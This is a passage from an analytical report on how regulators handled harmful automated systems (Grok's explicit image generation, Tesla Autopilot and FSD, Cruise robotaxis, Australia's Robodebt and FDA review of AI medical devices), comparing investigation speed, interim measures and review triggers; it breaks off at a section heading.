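Malaysia and Britain each received X's first reply four days after contacting the company, and each took its main step about a week after that contact. Malaysia blocked Grok, while Britain opened an investigation. The Star's *MCMC blocks Grok AI chatbot over sexually explicit content* (2026) quotes the Malaysian regulator's reasons, which were that X's answers relied mainly on users reporting bad images and did not address the risks in the tool's design. The objection is sound because a woman can report a picture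 of herself only after others may have seen it.

Malaysia's order blocking Grok was a good example of an interim measure. According to Bernama, the regulator called it precautionary, said it would stay in place until there were effective safeguards, especially for women and children, and remained open to talks. Bernama's *MCMC Lifts Temporary Access Restriction On Grok* (2026) reports that the regulator lifted the block on 23 January, two days after meeting X, based on X's confirmation that the safeguards were in place. AI Forensics had found Grok still producing explicit images only four days before the block was lifted, so a test by the regulator would have been worth the extra day.

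Indonesia gave broader reasons for blocking Grok. Bernama's *Indonesia Temporarily Blocks Access To Grok Over AI-Generated Deepfake Concerns* (2026) reports that the communications minister called sexual deepfakes made without consent a serious violation of human rights and dignity. *Grok blocked* (2026), in the newsletter Nusantara Notes, describes its writer still using Grok inside X two days later. If that was typical, Indonesia had blocked the separate app but not the account on X that was publishing the pictures. British law, by contrast, covered the account but largely not the app.

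None of the blocks stopped the surge, because X's paywall came before them. They may have hastened the 14 January limit, but by then X also faced investigations in Britain and France and demands from India, so nobody can isolate the blocks' effect. The Singapore research institute RSIS (2026) describes the blocks as conditional and corrective, meant to last until xAI and X complied with local law and built stronger safeguards.

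### X's position and the free-speech objection

X said it had "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation and non-consensual nudity. Politis' *'X' Rated* reports that X also said it had removed the sexualised images of children and banned the users responsible. Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok* reports that Musk accused the British government of looking for an excuse for censorship.

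The free-speech argument against blocking all of X is strong, because a block would cut off every British user to stop one feature. Ofcom gave much the same reason for its caution. The argument is much weaker against suspending only that feature, since people could have kept posting as before.

Deciding which pictures to prohibit is harder. Bouchaud identified over 350 public figures in Grok's pictures, about a third of them politicians, and a rule against showing any real person in a swimsuit also rules out some satire and pictures of consenting adults. AI Forensics argues that laws limited to "sexually explicit" pictures are too narrow because they miss real abuse, such as an edited photograph that removes a Muslim woman's hijab.

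### Eleven months later

Neither Ofcom nor the Commission had reached a decision by early December 2026. Ofcom last updated its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) on 14 October, 275 days after opening the case, and had not yet issued even a provisional notice. After X closed a gap in its age checks, Ofcom had narrowed the case to illegal content and set aside the duties to protect children without making a finding on them. It promised another update before the end of the year. Britain's data protection regulator opened its own investigation in February.

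Ofcom's investigation brought changes before any ruling. According to Ofcom, SpaceXAI, as xAI is now called, restricted pictures of real people in revealing clothing on the separate Grok service, and later stopped people in Britain from making or viewing pornographic images there. A company under investigation has reason to fix problems before the regulator decides, but these changes came after the people in the pictures had been harmed.

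The Commission's case was also still open when Vergnolle wrote on 3 December, 311 days after it began. An earlier Commission case against X took about two years and ended in December 2025 with a €120 million fine, partly for misleading blue checkmarks. *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) reports that X is asking the EU's General Court to annul the fine and that the US Justice Department applied in September to support X's challenge. The Commission tells critics who call it hesitant that its decisions have to survive in court and that it wants better services more than fines, according to inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien*. Italy's annulled fine against OpenAI shows that such penalties can be overturned, though in that case delay had helped the company.

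The daily harm fell sharply in mid-January, so the slow cases now mainly prolong regulatory uncertainty. Other platforms still don't know whether they may leave a built-in AI tool out of their risk reports. An EU ban on "nudification" tools took effect in the first week of December, but Vergnolle doubts that adding new provisions is better than enforcing the old ones. The Commission's order that X preserve its internal records on Grok runs only until the end of 2026.

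## Tesla Autopilot: an investigation that took years

The laws that regulators applied to Grok were only a few years old. Defective cars are a much older problem, and the US agency that handles them can order manufacturers to make repairs. Even so, 851 days passed between the start of its investigation into Tesla's Autopilot and a recall, and drivers could use Autopilot throughout.

Autopilot combines a feature that holds a set speed and keeps a distance from the car ahead with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. The driver must watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment. Tesla also sells Full Self-Driving (FSD), which steers on city streets too and needs the same supervision.

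### How a defect investigation works

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), part of the Transportation Department, does most of its checking after a car goes on sale. Manufacturers certify for themselves that a new model meets federal standards, and they must recall it if it turns out to have a safety defect, meaning a fault that creates an unreasonable risk of a crash, or of death or injury in one. The stages below come from *NHTSA Has Not Fully Established and Applied Its Risk-Based Process for Safety* (2023), an audit by the department's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General.

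| Stage | What happens | NHTSA's target | Autopilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary evaluation | NHTSA requests data from the manufacturer and looks for a pattern | 120 days | 299 days |
| Engineering analysis | NHTSA inspects and tests vehicles and surveys owners | 365 days | 552 days to the recall, 687 to closure |
| Recall | The manufacturer tells owners and offers a free remedy | – | Filed 12 December 2023 |
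| Recall query | NHTSA checks whether the remedy works and covers enough vehicles | 120 days | No published result after 954 days |

A manufacturer can usually end the process at any point by recalling the cars, and most recalls happen without an investigation. In 2019 NHTSA received 75,267 complaints and oversaw 966 recalls, but opened only 88 investigations. If a manufacturer refuses to recall the cars, a panel reviews the evidence, and NHTSA can request a recall and finally order one.

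A recall seldom takes cars off the road. Owners keep driving until they get the repair, which for Tesla is often a software download. Autopilot therefore stays available by default from the first complaint to the last check. A recall of an AI medical device can likewise be a correction made on the spot.

### From 11 crashes to two million cars

NHTSA opened its preliminary evaluation on 13 August 2021 because Teslas on Autopilot kept hitting stationary emergency vehicles (NHTSA, *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes*, 2022). The evaluation began with 11 crashes and covered about 765,000 cars (Digital Trends, *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, 2026).

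The engineering analysis followed on 8 June 2022. Fortune (2022) reported that NHTSA had by then found 16 crashes into emergency vehicles and trucks with warning signs, with 15 injuries and one death. The investigation covered 830,000 cars, almost every Tesla sold in the United States since the start of the 2014 model year. Fortune added that NHTSA usually decides within a year of starting an engineering analysis. This one took 18 months to lead to a recall.

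Investigators used the time to study why drivers had not reacted. They reviewed video and data logs, tested cars and requested information from other manufacturers. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) calls Tesla an "industry outlier" for combining weak checks on the driver with a system that took a great deal of control. Drivers who tried to adjust the steering met resistance, and the adjustment then switched Autosteer off. The rival systems NHTSA tested paused and resumed by themselves, which made it easier for drivers to stay involved.

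NHTSA discussed its findings with Tesla in late 2023. On 12 December Tesla filed a recall of 2,031,220 cars, although Digital Trends notes that the company did not agree with the agency's analysis. The software update made alerts more prominent, made Autosteer easier to switch on and off, and added checks on the driver. It could also suspend Autosteer for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention.

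NHTSA closed the case on 25 April 2024. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) says that investigators had reviewed 956 crashes reported up to 30 August 2023. They set aside 489, mostly because the data were too thin, another driver was at fault or Autopilot was not in use. They sorted the other 467 into three groups:

- In 211 crashes, the front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or at least to brake for.
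- In 145, the car lost its grip and left the road, for example in the wet.
- In 111, the driver had switched off Autosteer without meaning to, and the car left the road.

All 13 fatal crashes that investigators analyzed were in the first group, and 14 people died in them. Investigators set aside another four fatal crashes for lack of data, so the count could be too low.

### Did the recall work?

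NHTSA opened a recall query on the day it closed the investigation. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes in cars that already had the update, none with recorded injuries. Part of the remedy worked only if the owner opted in, and drivers could easily reverse it. Tesla had also sent other updates that seemed to address the same problems, and NHTSA wanted to know why they were not in the recall. PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) reports that when the agency tested the car with its camera obscured, it could find no difference in when driver warnings began before and after the update.

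By January 2026 Tesla had installed the update in 2,007,492 cars, or 98.8% of the total, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That rate is very high for a recall, but it measures delivery, not whether drivers pay more attention. NHTSA does not appear to have published any result of the query by early December 2026.

### The same pattern with Full Self-Driving

NHTSA began looking at how FSD copes with sun glare, fog and dust on 17 October 2024, after four crashes. It moved to an engineering analysis 517 days later, by which time it had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal. The analysis covers about 3.2 million cars.

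The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) shows that Tesla reported the crash seven months later, on 27 June 2024, and the next day began developing an update to the software that detects poor visibility. A review time measured from the opening of the case leaves out the nearly 11 months between the crash and the opening. In August 2025 the agency opened a separate inquiry into whether Tesla reports crashes on time (NHTSA's *Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements*, 2025).

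The engineering analysis also started slowly. Its first information request, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), went to Tesla 106 days after the upgrade. The items NHTSA requested include the background to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". Tesla began moving its cars from radar and cameras to cameras alone in 2021. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* found that nearly all of the 55 documents on the public page for the case were either completely redacted or were Tesla's requests for redaction.

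Another case concerns cars that drove through red lights or into oncoming lanes with FSD on. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes with 23 injuries. Several happened at one intersection in Joppa, Maryland, where Tesla had taken action before the investigation opened in October 2025. Fourteen months after opening it, NHTSA had apparently not announced a decision on the wider problem.

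Crashes have continued. On 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove into a closed stretch of freeway in Fairfield, California, hit a parked patrol car and seriously injured two officers. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD on, but according to Digital Trends, investigators have not confirmed this. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported on federal filings about those crashes.

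Electrek reports that NHTSA closed an investigation into Tesla's Smart Summon feature without a recall because incidents were few and minor, while stating that this was not a finding that no defect existed. NHTSA acted much sooner on the Cybercab, a Tesla taxi without pedals or a steering wheel. On the day commercial service began in Austin, it opened an inquiry into how Tesla had certified the car (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). The taxis can carry passengers during the inquiry.

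### Why the agency misses its targets

The Autopilot investigation was not in the inspector general's sample, but its delays were typical. Of 27 investigations from 2018 and 2019, 26 had missed their time targets, as had seven of eight from 2021. In the earlier group, preliminary evaluations had been open for an average of 617 days and engineering analyses for 1,001. Eleven of the 27 were still open when the auditors counted, so the final averages must be higher. Preliminary evaluations from 2021 averaged 296 days, almost exactly as long as Autopilot's.

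NHTSA's staff blamed limited resources, a surge in correspondence, slow approvals by managers and manufacturers' requests for more time. In April 2021, one manufacturer asked to extend a June deadline. Managers agreed that month but did not tell the investigator, and the agency finished the paperwork four months after the original deadline.

The auditors found other causes. Investigators had to search several databases that could not exchange information, including a stopgap that NHTSA meant to use for six months and kept for nearly six years. They also often skipped the step that ranks problems by urgency. Of 182 potential defects under consideration in September 2021, 74 had no priority score, including some that involved fires or fuel leaks. Even high-priority problems could wait for months. The auditors picked the two top-ranked problems in each of five divisions, and more than eight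 months later NHTSA was still considering half of them and had not opened investigations.

Staffing alone can't explain this. The divisions concerned grew from 54 full-time employees in 2016 to 88 in 2021, yet opened about as many investigations as before. Automotive Fleet's *DOT Audit Criticizes Federal Safety Investigations* (2015) describes an earlier audit that criticised data analysis, staff size and training. In early 2025 NHTSA announced it would lay off 4% of its employees at the direction of the Department of Government Efficiency, which Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, effectively led. According to Land Line, the agency said the layoffs would not affect its Tesla investigations.

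NHTSA disputes what the missed targets mean. It told the inspector general that it presses manufacturers for repairs throughout an investigation and may keep a case open to supervise them. The Autopilot case partly supports this because Tesla filed the recall 135 days before the case closed, but the recall still came long after the target date.

Slow reviews can also leave a sound product under suspicion. In June 2023 NHTSA began reviewing a petition claiming that an electronic fault made Teslas accelerate by themselves. It rejected the claim on 4 December 2026 and blamed driver error, according to Teslarati's *Tesla gets a big win regarding 2.2 million vehicle sudden acceleration recall*. The decision took 1,254 days, while federal rules allow 120, although the petitioner kept sending material until mid-2025.

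### Did the delay cost lives?

The slow investigation cannot be blamed for all 14 deaths, because the crashes go back to January 2018 and the investigation opened in August 2021. NHTSA splits its figures at August 2022, a year later.

| Period | Fatal crashes | Deaths | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2018 to August 2022 | 9 | 10 | Only the last year fell within the investigation |
| August 2022 to August 2023 | 4 | 4 | Entirely within the investigation |

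At least four people therefore died during the investigation in the kind of crash it covered. The number is higher if any of the first ten died after August 2021, or if anyone died in such a crash between September 2023 and the recall, a period NHTSA monitored but left out of its count.

How many people an earlier remedy would have saved is a separate question. If NHTSA had met both targets, it would have finished by 11 December 2022, a year before the actual recall. The second period's death rate implies about four deaths in that extra year. A count that small is consistent with an underlying rate of anywhere from one to ten deaths a year.

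The estimate also depends on how well the update works. There was room for better warnings, since the hazard was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of the 109 frontal crashes where NHTSA could measure this. One person was killed in Warrenton, Virginia, in July 2023, during the extra year, when a Tesla hit a tractor-trailer that an attentive driver could have seen in time. But the drivers in these crashes had met Tesla's own test for paying attention, so a remedy had to make that test stricter. If the update prevents half of such deaths, the year's delay led to about two deaths, but if it prevents a tenth, the delay may well have led to none.

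A rough comparison suggests that crashes were less frequent after the update. NHTSA counted 216 crashes across its three groups in the year to August 2023, or 18 a month. The 20 crashes in updated cars occurred over roughly four months, or five a month. But this may overstate the drop, because NHTSA listed those 20 as grounds for an inquiry and did not present them as a full count, and some owners presumably got the update weeks into the period.

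The recall query could settle whether the update fixed the defect, so delay in the query may now matter more than delay in the original investigation did. If the update is weak, two million cars still have much the same defect.

The visibility case shows that even a prompt update may do little. *Tesla faces wider probe of self-driving feature* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that, according to Tesla, newer software would have prevented three of the nine crashes. NHTSA says more cautiously that the update "may have affected" three. In both accounts, Tesla's analysis did not find that the update would have made a difference in the other six.

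### Tesla's safety argument

Tesla has long argued that Autopilot makes driving safer. In its safety report for the last quarter of 2023, the company gave a rate of one crash per 5.4 million miles with Autopilot and one per million miles without it, and put the US average at one per 670,000 miles. If these figures measured Autopilot's effect, switching it off would cause deaths, and the cost model would include them in *b*, the benefit lost per day.

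The comparison with the national average is of little use to either side because the two figures cover different kinds of crashes. Tesla mostly counts crashes in which an airbag or another explosive safety device went off, whereas the national figure covers crashes reported to the police. NHTSA found that airbags deploy in only 18% of those. Counting only airbag crashes would raise the national figure to about 3.7 million miles per crash and shrink Autopilot's advantage from eightfold to about one and a half times. But the same correction would imply that Teslas without Autopilot crash nearly four times as often as the average car, which is hard to believe. Tesla's count also includes crashes that set off devices such as seat-belt tensioners, which may fire in milder crashes.

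Comparing Teslas with and without Autopilot avoids that problem but has another one, because people use Autopilot mostly on highways, where there are fewer crashes per mile. Suppose Autopilot has no effect on crashes, and that cars crash once every 4 million miles on highways and once every 800,000 miles elsewhere. If 95% of Autopilot miles but only 30% of other miles are on highways, Tesla would record one crash per 3.3 million miles with Autopilot and one per 1.05 million without, making Autopilot look three times as safe. These numbers are invented, but they show how much of the gap the type of road could explain.

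Tesla also misses some crashes, because its cars can report one only if they have a mobile connection and the antenna survives. NHTSA found Autopilot crashes that this system had not reported to the company. But automatic reporting may also make Tesla look worse than rivals that rely mainly on customer complaints. NHTSA says this does not fully explain the difference, and that it considered how the crashes happened as well as how many there were.

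This evidence doesn't show that Autopilot is more dangerous than ordinary driving. The case for a faster remedy doesn't depend on that, because the recall left Autopilot on and changed only the warnings and controls. Tesla could have sent out stricter interim warnings in 2021 with little inconvenience to careful drivers. The main risk was that some people would find the alerts annoying and stop using Autopilot, which would reduce safety only if Tesla is right that Autopilot is safer than ordinary driving.

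### Cruise: suspended after 22 days

California acted much faster against Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. On 24 October, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits to operate without a human driver, with immediate effect.

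The department said the cars were unsafe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. According to the department, Cruise did not show it the part of the video with the dragging when they first met. Cruise said it did. The company later admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report about the crash.

The law explains much of the difference in speed. Cruise needed a state permit to run cars without drivers, and the department could suspend it if the cars posed an unreasonable risk. Autopilot needs no such permit because a human driver is legally in charge, so NHTSA had to build a case that the product was defective. It also needed evidence from more than one crash to show that Autopilot's warnings were too weak for drivers in general, whereas a single video was enough to show that a Cruise car could drag someone. Some of NHTSA's extra time was therefore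 unavoidable.

Suspending Cruise's service also disrupted the public less. The company had only several hundred driverless cars, and its passengers could take another taxi. Cruise could still test in California with a safety driver on board.

The department set no end date, but it told Cruise what it had to do to apply for the permits again. Within weeks Cruise had a fix for how its cars behave after a collision, and in November it recalled the software in 950 of them to apply it. Regaining regulators' trust was harder, and Cruise had still not resumed driverless rides in San Francisco when General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

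## Robodebt: successful appeals that did not stop the system

Regulators decided when to examine Grok and Autopilot, whereas people in Australia who received a welfare debt from an automated system nicknamed Robodebt could start a review themselves by appealing to a tribunal. Hundreds of them won, but the system kept raising debts by the same method for more than two and a half years after a tribunal member ruled that method unlawful.

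Robodebt was an automated calculation that used no machine learning and could have been done on a pocket calculator. It matters here because the way the government handled reviews allowed even this simple fault to continue for years.

### How an average became a debt

Australian welfare recipients who work report their income every fortnight, and the law generally bases each payment on what they earned in that fortnight. The tax office held only the totals that employers had reported, often for a whole year. Centrelink, the payments agency of the Department of Human Services, spread each total evenly over the fortnights it covered and compared the result with what the person had reported. According to *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* (Kyrou, 2024), the department then asked the person to explain any gap, and if the person did not reply or the department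 rejected the explanation, it assumed an overpayment, raised a debt and added a 10% "recovery fee".

A hypothetical fruit picker earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year. (All sums in this case are in Australian dollars.) For the other half, she earns nothing and claims a benefit of $600 a fortnight, which falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above $100. Her employer reports $26,000 for the year, an average of $1,000 a fortnight.

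| Per fortnight | 13 fortnights with work | 13 fortnights without work |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income | $2,000 | $0 |
| Income after averaging | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit she received | None claimed | $600 |
| Benefit due on the averaged income | None claimed | $150 |

The system would calculate that she had received $450 too much in each of 13 fortnights. With the fee, it would demand $6,435 from her, although she owed nothing.

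Averaging gives the right answer for a person on steady wages, but many people on benefits have casual or seasonal jobs. An expert who advised the later public inquiry writes in The Conversation that averaging works especially badly for students, because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide. Before Robodebt, compliance officers checked the most suspicious files by hand and often asked employers for details. Robodebt dropped that step and left recipients to disprove the figure, sometimes for work done as long ago as 2010–11.

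### Warnings from 2014 to 2019

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, established most of what outsiders know about the scheme. The dates below come mainly from the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report* (2023) and from Kyrou.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2014 | Government lawyers advise that averaging is inconsistent with welfare law |
| July 2015 | The scheme starts, with staff doing part of the work |
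| July 2016 | The online system goes live |
| 8 March 2017 | Tribunal member Terry Carney rules the method unlawful |
| May 2018 | A recommendation within the department warns that an appeal would expose the method |
| November 2019 | The government concedes a test case and stops relying on averages alone |
| 2020 | The government cancels the debts, starts refunds and settles a class action |

The legal warning came from the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy. Human Services' own analysis in 2014 showed that just over 95% of averaged debts differed from the amount staff calculated by hand. In January 2015 a Social Services official again advised strongly against the plan. Human Services responded by removing the references to averaging from its briefing. The proposal that reached senior ministers in March stated that there would be "no change to how income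 is assessed".

Amid loud criticism in early 2017, the acting head of Human Services asked for legal advice on averaging. The Royal Commission found that the department's permanent head stopped that work, fearing that the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, would learn that the scheme was unlawful. It also found that the two departments had deceived the Ombudsman's office, which blocked one of the best chances to end the scheme.

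The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) has since examined some of this conduct, covering six people whom the Royal Commission had referred to it. *NACC's non-public 'Robodebt Six' hearings failed us all*, an opinion piece in Independent Australia, argues that accounts of the Myrtleford findings all but exonerated the former head of Human Services and Scott Morrison, the minister who took the scheme to cabinet.

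Appeals went to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which could examine each debt from scratch. Before ruling on one in March 2017, Carney, a law professor, sent written questions to Human Services and invited it to the hearing. The department did not attend, left two of his questions unanswered and did not address whether averaging was lawful. Carney held that averaged tax data could not prove an overpayment, and he made four more such rulings that year.

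Between 2016 and 2022, tribunal members questioned the legal basis of averaging in 431 first-tier decisions and accepted its use in around 114, according to Kyrou. In the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*, the minister who later took over the portfolio counted 424 adverse decisions. Human Services did not appeal any of them to the tribunal's second tier.

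A single Federal Court case, brought by a 33-year-old local government worker, ended the practice. The Australian Times reports that the government conceded every point a week before its defence was due. The court declared her debt notice invalid because the decision-maker could not have been satisfied that she owed the money.

### What the scheme cost

*Fearful and forceless* (Jones) reports that the scheme raised $1.73 billion in debts against 433,000 people. The government wrongly recovered more than $750 million of this from 381,000 of them, according to The New Daily (2023). *Rewinding Robodebt* (Browne and Brumby-Rendell, 2020), by two legal aid lawyers, puts the refunds announced by October 2020 at $721 million for 373,000 people, or about $1,900 each. The government also set aside almost 50,000 debts on which nobody had paid anything. The New Daily puts the class action settlement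 at $1.2 billion.

Repayment could not undo all the harm. Human Services took money from current benefits and tax refunds, and sent private debt collectors after people who did not respond. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes how markers meant to protect vulnerable people often lapsed from their files. In an early pilot, about 60% of recipients had not replied to the department, so officials knew before the national launch that many people would never contest the department's figure.

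The Royal Commission knew of a number of people with alleged debts who had died by suicide. By July 2017 the minister for human services, Alan Tudge, knew of at least two whose families had named the scheme as a factor. After one death, the department checked whether its staff had followed procedure. The man had reported depression and suicidal thoughts in 2015, but the department missed that his record should have carried a marker. None of the deaths led either department to examine how it was raising debts.

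### What the government said in its defence

Officials argued that averaging was an old practice and that they used it only as a last resort. The first claim is partly true. Centrelink had averaged incomes before, but rarely, and usually with the recipient's agreement and other evidence that their pay had been regular. Under Robodebt, the average was sufficient evidence by itself whenever someone failed to satisfy the department, so the "last resort" applied to everyone who didn't reply.

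Ministers also said they were recovering taxpayers' money from people who were not entitled to it. When critics pointed out that a fifth of the letters sent between July and December 2016 had led to no debt, the department denied that this was an error rate. That figure could not be used to work out how often the system was right, because the other four fifths included debts based on averages.

Tudge changed the process in early 2017. Staff now had to take a manual step before the system could use an average, and the department paused averaging from February to August for people who had received a letter but not finished their review. The Royal Commission accepts that he partly meant to make the scheme work better and that he felt bound by the cabinet's decision. But he left averaging in place, and so did his successors until 2019.

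The department reasoned that because tribunal members disagreed, it could keep using averages. It also concluded that the adverse decisions contained no legal error, so it had no ground for an appeal. Both arguments make sense for a ruling that turns on one person's payslips, but not for Carney's, which held the method itself unlawful. If the department found no legal error in that ruling, it had no basis for continuing. The recommendation of May 2018 gives a better explanation, because it warned that a challenge would put averaging "squarely into the public arena" and might undermine the whole scheme.

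### Correcting a decision and reviewing the system

A tribunal hearing an appeal decides whether one person owes one debt. Deciding whether the method can establish a debt at all requires a review of the system. Human Services could obey every ruling against it by cancelling the debt in question, and keep sending letters to other people. The 431 adverse decisions amount to about one for every thousand people with a debt.

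Successful first-tier appeals did not stop the department from using the system on other people. The tribunal heard these cases in private and did not publish its decisions, so a person appealing in 2018 could not cite what Carney had written in 2017. Kyrou points out that the department's duty to litigate fairly meant it should have told the tribunal about the ruling in later cases, but it did not. An appeal to the second tier would have led to a hearing with both sides present and usually to a published decision. A further appeal to a court could have produced a ruling that bound the department.

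The department was almost the only party with a reason to appeal to the second tier. Recipients who won had what they wanted, and few tribunal applicants have lawyers. Austaxpolicy describes the only case that had reached the second tier early in the public dispute. The recipient appealed only because Centrelink's revised figure still seemed too high. By then Centrelink had accepted that it needed his actual fortnightly earnings, so the legality of averaging was no longer at issue. In AUSPUBLAW's *Robo-Debt Illegality* (2018), Carney wrote that Centrelink did not appeal because of what seemed a deliberate policy, and described the result as justice "administered in secret".

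No one in the department was counting the losses. The manager of the appeals branch told the Royal Commission that her 400 staff could not read all of the tribunal's 13,000 decisions a year. That is a good reason to sort decisions by why the department lost, which takes far less work than having everyone read everything. The adverse rulings on averaging came to about 60 a year over seven years, or one in 200 of the tribunal's decisions, and would have been easy to miss among unsorted decisions. The law required the head of Social Services to consider relevant rulings, and the Royal Commission found that no one had passed them on.

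### When a count of appeals would have started a review

The department could have adopted a rule that repeated losses on appeal would trigger a review of the method. Accidents and complaints can also trigger a review, but successful appeals have the advantage that an independent person has already examined the evidence.

The rule should count appeals that the agency loses for the same reason. An appeal that succeeds because someone found an old payslip is little evidence of a fault in the system, but five that succeed because averaged income does not prove a debt point to the same fault. The rule should compare this count with the number of appeals on the issue, not the total number of debts, because most people never appeal and the total would make any count look small.

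| Trigger | When it would have fired | Time before the government stopped |
|---|---|---|
| One reasoned ruling that the method is unlawful | 8 March 2017 | About 32 months |
| Five such rulings | By the end of 2017 | At least 22 months |
| Adverse rulings on 1% of all debts | Never | – |

A low threshold is unlikely to halt a sound system by chance. If a lawful method lost on a point of law in one appeal out of 20, the probability of its losing five or more of the first 20 would be about 0.3%. Averaging lost in 79% of the decisions that went for or against it, and at that rate it would typically have lost five times within the first six or seven. The early rulings may have split differently. Because people who appeal probably have stronger cases than those who don't, the count should trigger a review rather than settle whether the system is sound.

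Once the trigger was met, the department would have had a short deadline, perhaps 28 days, to appeal or stop using the method. It would also have had to tell its head and the Ombudsman, and hand over its legal advice. The duty to hand over legal advice matters because the departments withheld the important facts from the Ombudsman's 2017 investigation.

While the review ran, the obvious interim measure was to stop raising debts on averages alone and continue with cases backed by payslips or employers' records. Little would have been lost, because Parliament had removed the six-year time limit on recovering welfare debts in late 2016, so genuine debts could still have been collected after a pause. In the terms of the cost model, *b* was small and *h* was large, so a stop was justified even if there was only a modest probability that the method was unlawful. Carney's first ruling came during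 the department's own partial pause, which officials would only have had to widen and extend.

Most of the people the scheme reached came after that point. In its response to the Royal Commission, the Australian Government counts 220,439 reviews under the version that ran before 2017 and 928,751, about four fifths of the total, under the two later versions. Not every review led to a debt, and some of the later ones began before March 2017. Even so, a trigger in March would probably have spared several hundred thousand people a demand to explain themselves.

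### What has changed since

The Administrative Review Tribunal replaced the Administrative Appeals Tribunal in October 2024. The new tribunal's president must publish decisions they consider legally significant, and must tell ministers and agencies about systemic problems. A senior panel can rule on an issue that affects many cases, and other members who are not judges must take its ruling into account. The tribunal can compel a department to attend. Parliament also revived the Administrative Review Council, which oversees the whole appeals system. The council had lost its funding in the 2015–16 budget, as Robodebt began.

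Kyrou, who headed the old tribunal when he described these powers, thinks they would have led to action by March 2017. He concedes that a department could still settle a test case to avoid a ruling, but notes that the president could alert ministers and the council anyway. His view is plausible, but the powers depend on someone noticing a pattern and choosing to act, and none requires action after a set number of losses or by a deadline.

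The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024) reports that in August 2024 the old tribunal cast doubt on how Social Services was recalculating debts affected by another method of assigning income to fortnights. In a discouraging early sign, the department announced in October that it would follow its own reading of the law. The Ombudsman also found that the four agencies it studied rarely started test cases and generally did not track why cases settled. But Services Australia, the successor to Human Services, now checks each incoming ruling for wider implications, which is most of what a trigger for review needs.

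A count of successful tribunal appeals can still be too low if earlier stages of review are slow. National Legal Aid (2025) says that some internal reviews, which come before the tribunal, take years, and asks for a legal time limit.

The Royal Commission also wanted a consistent legal framework for automated decisions and a body to audit them. Only four of 23 agencies with the power to automate decisions disclosed that they did so (IDM, *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems*). The government put the Attorney-General in charge of a framework in July 2026 (iTnews, *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*). In early November there was still no date for a draft, although public consultation had closed in January 2025 (Tin Tức, *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính*, 2026). In September, independent MP Kate Chaney introduced her own bill, which would require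 agencies to explain automated decisions and generally bar them from automating discretionary ones (OPAX, *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026*, 2026). Parliament passed a disability insurance bill in August despite fears that it would bring more automation (Weisenberger, *Robodebt encore?*, 2026).

A tool that sets funding levels for older people's home care has already tested the new arrangements. It became mandatory in November 2025, and human assessors could not override its results. The health department received 834 requests for internal review, and by April 2026 the Ombudsman was investigating. UA.News' *Омбудсман Австралії назвав алгоритм оцінки догляду за літніми несправедливим*, summarising a *Guardian* report, says the Ombudsman's findings, reported in October, called the algorithm unreasonable and unfair. An outside examination of the whole system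 therefore took less than a year, far less time than with Robodebt. The tool nevertheless remained in use. Since July assessors have been able to refer wrong results to the department, but the Ombudsman doubts that this is enough.

Australia has also suspended automated welfare penalties for a long time without settling the doubts about them. Brookes (2026) reports in *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot* that the government was about to resume some of its most severe automated penalties in late October 2026, more than two years after it began suspending them over computer errors and failures to apply the law properly. The employment department says it is making the necessary IT changes and improving staff guidance, but welfare advocates say it has not shown how it fixed the unlawful decisions.

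## AI medical devices: planned changes, recalls and review deadlines

Australian departments could keep using an automated method without showing anyone outside that it worked, but a company must satisfy the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling AI software for medical use in the United States, and may have to do so again when it changes the product. The FDA has run such safety gates for decades, so researchers can count the devices that later had problems and measure how long the reviews took.

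### How the FDA clears an AI device

In August 2026, *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* reported 1,357 AI-enabled devices on the American market, 78% of them in radiology. Nearly all went through the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that a device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. The older device may itself have passed by comparison with a still older one, so a gap in the evidence can carry over from one device to the next. A new kind of device can take the De Novo route, in which the maker must show that it is safe and effective without relying on equivalence to an older device. High-risk devices, such as heart valves, need premarket approval, the most demanding route.

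The 510(k) route does not require makers to test a device prospectively, meaning on new patients as they arrive. Many makers test their software on stored images, and some report no clinical test.

### Approving changes in advance

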